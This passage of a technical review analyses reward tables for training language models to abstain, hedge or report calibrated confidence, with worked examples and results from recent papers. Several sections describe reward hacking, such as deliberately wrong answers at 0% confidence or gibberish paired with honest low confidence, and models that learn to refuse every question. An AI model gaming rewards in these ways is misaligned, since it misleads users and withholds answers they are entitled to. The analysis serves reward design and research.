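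*TIAR* in its final form doesn't put the new value into the reward at all. Consider a group with one correct answer, three errors and four abstentions. Under the three-value table, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.89. Raising the reward of the abstentions to 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 would raise the group's mean and lower that advantage to 1.26, which weakens the signal from a rare success. Pan and colleagues instead calculate the advantages from the three-value table and then add $1 - 2\hat p$ to those of the abstentions. If *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, an abstention then leads the average attempt by

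$$(1-2\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{s} + 1\right).$$

The second factor is always positive, so this version also switches from favouring abstention to favouring an answer at 0.5.

*TIAR* trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions, some of which a model should decline to answer. It compared its method with the fixed three-value reward and several fine-tuning methods, but not with a binary reward. The main measure is abstention F1, which combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstained.

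For Llama, *TIAR* had a higher F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is about what chance would produce. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the fixed reward. According to the abstract, *TIAR* has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the paper's main results it is best or tied for best in two of six for Llama and three of six for Qwen. All results come from a single training run. The adjustment at a third of its strength did worse than both no adjustment and the full adjustment, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. These results are what one would expect from a method that does not change the threshold.

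Wei and colleagues had tried a simpler reward that varied by prompt. If none of 256 sampled answers to a question was correct, an abstention earned +1 and anything else −1. Adding this to the binary reward reduced errors from 47.7% to 38.3%, because it changed the best response on those questions from guessing to abstaining. Adding it to the three-value reward left errors at about 19%, because that reward already makes abstaining best when *q* is close to 0.

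### Abstaining part-way through reasoning

A model often can't tell whether it will succeed until it has started working on a problem. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model stop at any token. A finished answer earns the sparse reward. Stopping earns a fallback value *r*, which represents the worth of what happens next, such as passing the question to an expert. The value of a draft is the probability that it will end in a correct answer if the model continues. The model stops when this value falls below *r*, which is Chow's rule applied at each token, with the value of the draft in place of *q*.

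Suppose *q* is 0.6 at the start and *r* is 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1. After a few lines, the draft is sound with probability 5/8 and flawed otherwise. Sound drafts end correctly 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. Finishing every draft gives an average reward of 0.6. Abstaining on the flawed ones raises it to 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75. The chance of a correct answer falls only from 0.60 to 0.56, while the chance of an error falls from 0.40 to 0.06. Abstaining this way loses much less sparse reward than abstaining on whole prompts, because the model mostly abandons attempts that were going to fail.

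The rule can also stop too early. Suppose *q* is 0.3 at the start, a quarter of drafts are sound, and finishing a sound draft earns 0.9 on average. The rule stops before the first token because 0.3 is below 0.5, and it earns 0.5. If the model instead wrote a few lines and then stopped only the flawed drafts, it would earn 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The rule should compare *r* with the value of continuing with the option to stop later, which is higher than the value of continuing to the end.

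Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule never does worse than finishing every answer, which holds in this example too (0.5 against 0.3). When they compare it with rules that decide at one fixed position, they subtract a term for drafts that look bad early and then recover. Their proof that the rule is optimal covers only a model that is already at least as good as every policy that never abstains. If every question has a correct answer, such a model would always give it, so stopping would have no benefit.

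In practice, a small network has to estimate the value of a draft from the language model's internal activations. Davidov and colleagues trained such networks for Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models without changing the models. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered every problem. When it abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

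These gains in accuracy among answered problems come with a large loss in sparse reward. At 90% abstention, Phi-3 solved about 6% of all problems instead of 16%, and Qwen about 9% instead of 43%. Abstaining this often would make sense only if the fallback were good or errors were very harmful.

### Do these rewards teach blanket refusal?

Under the table of 1, 0 and −λ, refusing every prompt is optimal only when the model can't recognise any group of prompts with *q* above the threshold. Refusing everything earns exactly 0, and answering such a group would earn more. This is relevant to the common objection that a model rewarded for "I don't know" will learn to say it to everything. In the example with three prompts, refusing all of them is optimal once λ is greater than 9, since the threshold is then above 0.9.

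In the puzzle experiments, the model trained with λ = 20 did abstain on everything, as the objection predicted. But the model trained with λ = 10 earned 0.559 when scored with a penalty of 20, so a model of the same size could do much better under that reward. Training failed to reach a policy that the reward favoured over always abstaining. *KARL* (2026) reports similar collapses under the fixed three-value reward, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives them from how training updates work.

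In other cases, the reward table itself makes refusing nearly everything close to optimal. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned +1 and an error −1, while the reward for abstaining varied between runs. No run used a binary reward, but the abstention reward of −0.5 comes close, since neither model abstained at that value. The results are percentages of about 100 test questions.

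| Value of an abstention | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite refused every question and earned 0.30 per question. The Granite model trained with an abstention reward of 0 answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. Under the 0.3 table, its behaviour would earn 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.32. Total refusal was therefore not quite optimal, but the difference is far too small to measure with 100 questions. A weak model facing a threshold of 0.65 maximizes its reward by refusing most of the time. Qwen could answer more questions correctly,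 and it kept answering under the same table. A designer therefore can't tell whether an abstention reward is too high without knowing how good the model is.

A reward for abstaining need not produce blanket refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model on CRAG with a three-value reward that made abstaining worthwhile only at low *q*, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model can usually answer. It abstained on only 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the 83.0% it got before training. A version fine-tuned instead on example answers, with "I don't know" as the target for questions it had failed, abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right.

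Refusal can still spread to questions that the training data did not cover. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer from supplied documents and to refuse when the documents lacked the answer. A correct refusal received the same reward as a correct answer, and a wrong refusal received the same penalty as a wrong answer. Ignoring the other terms in the reward, refusing is optimal when the probability that the documents lack the answer is higher than the probability that the model's answer is right.

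After training with this reward, the model's rate of wrong refusals on answerable questions rose from 9.9% to 35.9%, averaged over four datasets. On BeerQA, the dataset used for training, it rose only from 7.5% to 11.4%. On StrategyQA, whose questions often need reasoning steps that the documents don't state, it rose from 9.2% to 64.2%. The reward table discouraged wrong refusals, but the model never received that reward on StrategyQA questions. Even on BeerQA, the rate reached 28.7% when the researchers mixed irrelevant documents with the relevant ones. Adding a reward for reasoning relevant to the question lowered the four-dataset average to 28.2%, which is still nearly three times the untrained model's rate.

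## What do finer grades of confidence make optimal?

Under the three-value table, the best policy gives the same plain answer at *q* = 0.55 and at *q* = 0.99, so a user can't tell how likely the answer is to be right. A designer can add a category for hedged answers, such as "Probably 1912, but I'm not certain". A hedged answer would normally earn less than a confident one when right and lose less when wrong.

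### Each category is a straight line

A category that earns $r^+$ for a right answer and $r^-$ for a wrong one has an expected reward of $q\,r^+ + (1-q)\,r^-$, where *q* is the probability that the answer is right. Plotted against *q*, this is a straight line from $r^-$ at *q* = 0 to $r^+$ at *q* = 1. An abstention that always earns 0 is a flat line. The best category at any *q* is the one with the highest line there, and the highest lines together form the upper envelope. A category whose line stays below the envelope is never optimal. If its line touches the envelope only at a corner, the category ties with its neighbours there and is never strictly best.

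Three reward tables each give +1 for a confident correct answer, −1 for a confident wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. They differ only in the values for a hedged answer.

| Hedged answer (right / wrong) | Abstaining is best | Hedging is best | Confident answer is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 / −0.2 | *q* below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.667 | above 0.667 |
| +0.5 / −0.5 | below 0.5 | never strictly | above 0.5 |
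| +0.9 / 0 | never strictly | 0 to 0.909 | above 0.909 |

In the first table, the hedged line is 0.8*q* − 0.2. It crosses 0 at *q* = 0.25 and meets the confident line, 2*q* − 1, at *q* = 2/3. In the second table, the hedged line is *q* − 0.5, which is half the confident line, so it always lies between the confident line and 0, and all three categories tie at *q* = 0.5. In the third table, the hedged line is 0.9*q*, which is above 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right.

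The confident line and the abstention line cross at *q* = 0.5, where both are 0. A hedge is optimal for some range of *q* only if its line passes above that point, which happens when its reward for being right is larger than its penalty for being wrong. Abstention remains optimal for some range of *q* only if a wrong hedge carries a penalty.

The order of the outcomes' values doesn't determine when each response is best. The first two tables rank the outcomes the same way, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, abstained, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. But hedging is best over about 40% of the range in one table and never strictly best in the other. In the third table, abstaining ties with a wrong hedge. A penalty of 0.01 for the wrong hedge would restore the order, but abstaining would then be best only when *q* is below about 0.011.

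A hedged answer still contains an answer, so hedging instead of abstaining can produce more correct answers. In the earlier example of three prompts with *q* = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the best policy hedges on the last two when the hedge is set at +0.6/−0.2. If correct hedged answers count as correct, the expected number of correct answers is then 1.8, the same as under the sparse reward, compared with 1.5 without the hedge. Under the third table, the best policy answers every prompt that the model has any chance of getting right.

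### Certainty-based marking

Examiners used tables like this long before anyone trained language models with them. In certainty-based marking, a student answers a question and also chooses a certainty level from 1 to 3. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers who use the online learning platform Moodle, lists the marks and credits the approach to Gardner-Medwin of University College London.

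| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *q* | *q* below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4*q* − 2 | 2/3 to 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9*q* − 6 | above 0.8 |

The first two lines meet at *q* = 2/3, where *q* = 4*q* − 2, and the last two meet at *q* = 0.8, where 4*q* − 2 = 9*q* − 6. These match the 67% and 80% in the guide. A blank earns 0, and an answer at level 1 can't earn less, so leaving a question blank is never strictly best.

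Students can apply such a scheme reasonably well after practice. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams at UCL, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. For each confidence level they used, most students' success rates fell within the range where that level was the best choice. Gardner-Medwin then recalculated each exam paper's score as if the student had used the best level for each group of answers. Correcting for underconfidence raised the score by more than 2% on 18% of papers, and correcting for overconfidence did so on 3.1%.

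### From levels to probabilities

A designer can keep adding levels until the model simply states a probability. Let *c* be the stated confidence, $f(c)$ the reward if the answer is right and $g(c)$ the reward if it is wrong. Each value of *c* is a category whose line runs from $g(c)$ to $f(c)$.

A proper scoring rule is a reward under which reporting one's true probability is best. In terms of the graph, the line for confidence *c* must reach the envelope at *q* = *c*. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less. A standard example is the Brier score, which subtracts the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its expected value is

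$$-q(1-c)^2 - (1-q)c^2 = -(c-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is largest at *c* = *q*.

Some natural-looking rules are not proper. *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025) describes a 1997 experiment in which students gained points equal to their confidence for a right answer and lost the same number for a wrong one. The expected mark is *c*(2*q* − 1), so a student does best by claiming full confidence when *q* is above 0.5 and as little as possible when it is below. The hedge at +0.5/−0.5 is this rule at *c* = 0.5, a report that no student or model would strictly prefer.

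Karlsson and Lunander keep the simple half of the rule, so a right answer earns *c* points, and work out the penalty that makes honesty best. A small increase in *c* raises the reward for a right answer at a rate of 1, so at *c* = *q* the expected gain and loss balance when

$$q + (1-q)\,g'(q) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g(c) = c + \ln(1-c) + \text{constant}.$$

The scheme's constant is chosen so that a blind guess earns 0 on average. On a question with four options, a wrong answer loses 0.24 points at 50% confidence, 1.45 at 90% and 3.66 at 99%. The formula has no finite value at 100%, so the penalty there is set at 5. In a statistics exam that used the scheme, most students judged their confidence fairly well, but on average they were overconfident at the high end and underconfident at the low end.

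### Confidence rewards as sums of abstention thresholds

In certainty-based marking, each confidence level adds one bet to those of the level below. Level 1 adds 1 mark for a right answer and subtracts nothing for a wrong one, so its threshold is 0. Moving to level 2 adds another mark for a right answer and subtracts 2 for a wrong one, which is worth accepting when *q* is above 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds another mark for a right answer and subtracts a further 4 for a wrong one, which is worth accepting when *q* is above 0.8.

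Each bet has the form of the earlier abstention table, with an error penalty of λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) for threshold *t*. The hedge at +0.6/−0.2 is a bet with threshold 0.25 and weight 0.6, and moving from it to a confident answer adds a bet with threshold 2/3 and weight 0.4. In the table with +0.5/−0.5, both bets have a threshold of 0.5, so there is no range of confidence in which a model would accept one and decline the other.

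Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that a whole class of confidence rewards consists of such bets. They call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets three requirements. Higher confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. Honest reporting must be optimal. And the expected reward of an honest model must never fall as its chance of being right rises. Their weak version of the definition, which allows ties, is satisfied by a smooth reward exactly when

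$$f(c) = f_0 + \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = g_0 - \int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt,$$

with a weight $w(t)$ that is never negative and constants such that $f_0 \ge g_0$. Stating a confidence of *c* amounts to accepting every bet with a threshold below *c* and declining the rest. Chow's rule gives the best choice for each bet separately, and an honest report makes all of those choices at once. If the weight is positive at every threshold, honesty is the only optimal report.

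The sparse reward is the case with no bets, where $f_0 = 1$ and $g_0 = 0$. It meets the weak definition because every report earns the same reward. Karlsson and Lunander's rule, up to its constant, gives every threshold the same weight.

The third requirement rules out rewards that make deliberate errors optimal. Under the Brier score alone, an honest model with *q* = 0.5 earns −0.25 on average, but it earns 0 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues describe the general version of this strategy. If an honest model earned less at *q* = 0.4 than at *q* = 0.1, it could raise its reward by making a real attempt only a quarter of the time, writing gibberish otherwise, and truthfully stating 10% confidence.

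On the graph, the requirement means that no line on the envelope may slope downwards. A line slopes downwards when a right answer earns less than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, a designer only has to check that $f_0 \ge g_0$ at the lowest confidence.

In practice, a model may have to choose from a fixed list of confidence values. Tan and colleagues show that the optimal choice is then the closest listed value above or below *q*, or the nearest end of the list if *q* lies outside it, so a fine list loses little precision.

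### Correctness plus a Brier score

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known reward of this kind, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $c$. The reward adds a Brier-score term to the sparse reward, so a right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$.

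| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The top and bottom rows reproduce the three-value table, with a report of 0% confidence in place of an abstention. The middle row is a hedge that is best between *q* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.75. RLCR also allows every confidence value between those in the rows. Expressed as a set of bets, RLCR gives the bet at threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$, so bets at high thresholds, which carry the largest penalties, get little weight.

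The theorem of Damani and colleagues has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. Among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct earns the most. The first part holds because the sparse term doesn't depend on *c*, so the Brier score alone decides which report is best. For the second part, an honest report earns

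$$q - q(1-q) = q^2,$$

which rises with *q*. So when a model chooses among answers with known chances of success, RLCR favours the same answer as the sparse reward and also rewards an honest report about it.

The balance between the two terms matters. Damani and colleagues consider rewards of $\lambda$ for a right answer minus a penalty $S(c,\text{outcome})$ from any proper scoring rule. (This λ is a reward for being right, not the error penalty of the abstention tables.) The correctness part of the theorem holds exactly when

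$$S(c,1) - S(c,0) \le \lambda \quad\text{for every } c.$$

The left side is how much more the rule penalises a right answer than a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2*c*, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. Doubling the weight of the Brier score without raising λ breaks the condition, even though the score is still bounded. An honest model then earns *q*(2*q* − 1) on average, which is negative below *q* = 0.5, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and earn 0.

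No λ is large enough for the logarithmic score, which gives ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. The score for a wrong answer exceeds the score for a right one by ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0. With λ = 1 and *q* = 0.1, an honest attempt earns about −0.23, while a deliberate error earns almost 0. Raising λ to 5 fixes that case but not *q* = 0.001. A designer can still use this score by forbidding very low confidence values. Only low confidence values cause this problem. Karlsson and Lunander's penalty is unlimited near 100% confidence, yet their rule is still non-hackable without its constant.

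### Where RLCR and the sparse reward can still differ

The theorem compares answers whose chances of success are fixed. But a model that reasons before answering also chooses a method, and some methods make it easier to tell whether the answer is right. Suppose a direct method is right 60% of the time and the model can't tell which answers are right. It states a confidence of 0.6 and earns an average RLCR reward of 0.36. A second method is right only 55% of the time but ends with a reliable check, so the model always knows whether it succeeded. It states a confidence of 1 or 0 and earns 0.55 on average. RLCR therefore favours the method with the check, although the sparse reward favours the direct one.

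Many users would prefer the method that RLCR favours in this example, but RLCR isn't policy invariant. Any strictly proper reward can change the best policy in this way, because its envelope curves upwards, so a model gains on average from knowing more about its own success. Multiplying the Brier score by a small weight *k* limits the effect. The added term then lies between −*k* and 0, so by the earlier bound the best policy's accuracy is at most *k* below that of the sparse optimum. At *k* = 0.1, the direct method earns 0.576 and is best again. Honest reporting remains optimal at any positive *k*, but a smaller weight gives the model less incentive to report accurately.

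### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary how much of the needed information the model received. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other question sets.

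| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Sparse reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Sparse reward plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR matched the sparse-reward model's accuracy to within a point and nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, its confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. The sparse-reward model is a weak baseline for calibration because its training never rewarded confidence reports. The classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether an answer is right, is a stronger baseline. RLCR did slightly better than the classifier without needing a second model.

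Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the model trained with the sparse reward to write the same uncertainty analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

The results in mathematics were more mixed. Accuracy was again almost the same (72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the sparse reward), and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But the classifier also reached 0.10, and it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one in about 78% of pairs, compared with 67% for RLCR. A model can have a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, so a designer who wants to know *which* answers to trust should look at both measures.

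Tan and colleagues tested what happens when the condition on λ fails. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a similarly altered version of HotpotQA and measured its accuracy at each level of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Sparse plus Brier score (the RLCR reward) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Sparse plus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
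| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the Brier term in the reward doubled, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This is expected because deliberate errors are optimal only below *q* = 0.5. Models trained with faulty rewards sometimes gave answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which suggests that this "hacking" is partly a form of abstention. If abstentions count as wrong, doubling the Brier term makes abstaining optimal below *q* = 0.5, the same threshold as in the three-value table.

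The results match the theory only roughly. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier score barely affected accuracy. On another, DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost 0 even on easy problems, although the model trained with the sparse reward got 53% of those right. Some of those problems must have had *q* above 0.5, where a real attempt earns more than a deliberate error. The non-hackable reward that weights all thresholds equally also lowered accuracy on DeepMath's easy problems, to 33%. Its optimum includes no deliberate errors, so something else must explain that drop.

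### Rewarding hedged wording alone

All of these rewards depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a grader also adds a bonus of 0.3 for cautious wording, without checking whether the caution was warranted. A confident answer earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong, while a hedged answer earns +1.3 or −0.7. Hedging then raises the expected reward by 0.3 at every *q*. The best policy hedges every answer, including those that are almost certainly right, so the hedge carries no information about how likely an answer is to be right.

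A fixed reward for hedging is worse. If any hedged answer earns 0.6, right or wrong, a confident answer is better only when *q* is above 0.8. Below that, the model earns the same 0.6 whether it attaches "I may be mistaken" to its best guess or to a random name, so it has no incentive to find the more likely answer.

Even when a hedge's reward depends on the outcome, the reward table determines what the hedge comes to mean. Under the values +0.6/−0.2, "probably" is the best wording for any answer with *q* between 0.25 and 0.667. A model that follows this policy perfectly would mislead a user who takes "probably" to mean "more likely than not". Moodle avoids words like "sure" in its marking scheme because they mean different things to different people, and instead gives students numbered levels with published marks. A designer who wants hedges in ordinary language can choose values that set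 the thresholds to match what readers understand by each phrase. To reserve "probably" for *q* between 0.5 and 0.8, for example, a hedged answer could earn +0.75 or −0.75 and a confident one +1 or −1.75, with abstention at 0.

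## Does training reach the policy that the reward table makes optimal?

Every threshold so far assumes that the model maximises the expected value of its reward table. But a KL penalty changes what training maximises, group normalisation rescales the rewards, and the same parameters control the model's behaviour on every prompt. Training on a table with sensible thresholds can therefore still produce a model that doesn't follow them.

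### The optimum with a KL penalty

For one prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$ and $R(y)$ its reward. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The best policy is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

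where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $R(y)$ and substitute it into the objective. The result is $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, and that divergence is 0 only when the two policies are the same.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. Doubling every reward does change the policy, because it has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

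Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of answering a prompt with *q* = 0.4, and it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so training changes only whether it answers. Under the three-value table, answering earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the optimal odds are $9 \times e^{-0.2/0.1}$, or about 1.2 to 1, so the model answers about 55% of the time even though the table alone makes abstaining best. Doubling all three values leaves the threshold at 0.5 but changes the odds to $9 \times e^{-4}$, so the model answers about 14% of the time. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* gives the same rule in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The optimal log-odds are the starting log-odds plus $1/\beta$ times the average reward for answering.

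A KL penalty also breaks some of the invariance found earlier. Without the penalty, if a model can always answer correctly, a table that gives 0.9 for an abstention has the same optimal policies as the sparse reward. But suppose the model starts with 30% right answers, 60% wrong ones and 10% abstentions, and training can shift probability freely among them. With the penalty at $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy under the sparse reward is right more than 99.9% of the time. If an abstention earns 0.9, the best policy is right 89% of the time and abstains 11%.

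Skalse and colleagues prove the matching result for soft-optimal policies, which maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a potential-based term, apart from changes that move reward between the random outcomes of a step without changing its average. Text generation has no such random outcomes, so that exception doesn't apply. The result also holds for training with a KL penalty, which is a bonus for randomness plus a fixed reward of $\beta\ln\pi_0(y)$. For finished responses with a terminal potential of zero, the two rewards can therefore differ only by a constant for each prompt.

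At the usual strengths, though, the KL penalty hardly moves the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* gives the typical range of $\beta$ as 0.001 to 0.05. At $\beta$ = 0.01, the model in the example would answer more often than not whenever *q* is above 0.489, which is close to the table's threshold of 0.5. If a trained model misses its threshold by a wide margin, a KL penalty of this size does not explain it.

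### How normalisation removes the size of a penalty

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group contains only two values, $r_H$ and a lower one $r_L$, and a fraction $\rho$ of the responses earn the higher one. The mean is $\rho r_H + (1-\rho)r_L$ and the standard deviation is $(r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. The advantages are therefore

$$A_H = \frac{(1-\rho)(r_H-r_L)}{(r_H-r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

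When a group contains only two of the three outcomes, the gap between their rewards cancels out of the update. The size of the penalty can affect the update only if the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Group of eight | Penalty λ | Advantage if right | If wrong | If abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, 6 abstained | 1 | – | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| 2 wrong, 6 abstained | 9 | – | −1.73 | 0.58 |
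| 1 right, 1 wrong, 6 abstained | 1 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1 right, 1 wrong, 6 abstained | 9 | 0.66 | −2.63 | 0.33 |

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation to explain why an earlier method, explicit risk thresholding, failed. In that method, the prompt states a target *p* between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p*/(1 − *p*) for an error. By Chow's rule, the best policy answers when *q* is above *p*, so one model should be able to serve users with different tolerances for error. But Wu and colleagues, who proposed the method and used GRPO to train a model with it, found that the model made about as many errors at one target as at another. They blamed the noise of training on many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues suggested instead that a single model lacks the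 capacity to follow every penalty.

He et al. repeated the experiment and counted the distinct reward values in each group. Groups with three values were rare and became rarer during training, while groups with a single value came to dominate. The model abstained at almost the same rate whether the target was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Their most direct evidence comes from an ablation in which they restored division by the standard deviation to a version of the method that did respond to the target. The curves for the three targets then overlapped again.

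The reward table still matters after normalisation. In the separate GRPO runs of Wei and colleagues, a higher reward for abstaining led to more abstentions. Each of those models had only one threshold to learn, and groups with all three outcomes could keep pushing the model in the same direction throughout training. In explicit risk thresholding, the model has to learn from the same weak signal to behave differently when a number in the prompt changes.

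### Keeping the size of the penalty

As a remedy, He and colleagues propose RLEC, which subtracts the group's mean but leaves out the division. Without the division, a few groups with high targets can dominate an update, because the penalty for an error is 9 at a target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by $(1-p)^b$. At a target of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 and an error earns −9 when *b* = 0, and they earn 0.1 and −0.9 when *b* = 1. The threshold is 0.9 in both cases. During training, *b* rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the penalties are large early and smaller later.

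He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with targets between 0 and 0.9, and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller RLEC model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, the fixed three-value reward or explicit risk thresholding hardly changed. When the target was 0 and the model had to answer, the RLEC model got 57.4% of questions right, slightly below the 58.2% for the model trained with the binary reward.

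So one model can roughly follow a stated target, but it was still well short of the optimum, since its answers were only 81% accurate when the prompt asked for 90%. The results also vary a lot by subject. He and colleagues score each answer 1 − *p* if right, −*p* if wrong and 0 if the model abstains, then average over the targets. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.477. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions of which it could answer about 5%, it scored −0.107, and the larger model scored slightly lower, at −0.132. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0.

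The ablations on *b* show that a reward can have the right thresholds and still be hard to learn from. The optimal answering rule is the same whether *b* is 1, 0.5 or 0. But with *b* fixed at 1, the abstention rates for different targets nearly overlapped during training. At 0.5 they separated late, and at 0 they separated early but fluctuated sharply. The choice of *b* affected overall accuracy and calibration scores on the test benchmarks much less than it affected how clearly the model separated the targets.

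### A controlled test of threshold rewards

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, directly tested whether it helps for the reward to follow the requested threshold. They trained Qwen3-14B to answer short factual questions, with a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 in the prompt. They used the RLEC reward with *b* = 1 and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Comparison runs used the same prompts but always had a threshold of 0.75 in the reward. They ran each version with three random seeds and tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in training.

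On questions from TriviaQA, the models trained with the matching reward scored 0.036 higher on average than those trained with the fixed one. The 99% confidence interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the matching reward scored lower in one of the three seeds. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points with the matching reward and by 2.2 points with the fixed one. The prompt alone could therefore account for the small drop.

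The KL penalty is an unlikely cause. Its strength was 0.04, so by the formula above, raising the threshold by 0.2 should lower the optimal log-odds of answering by 0.2/0.04 = 5, which divides the odds by about 150. Terven and colleagues instead point out that if all the responses in a group are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the change. For example, right and wrong answers earn 0.35 and −0.65 at a threshold of 0.65, and 0.15 and −0.85 at 0.85, so the gap is 1 in both cases. The model can learn what the threshold means only from groups that mix answers and abstentions. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this explains the differences between their seeds.

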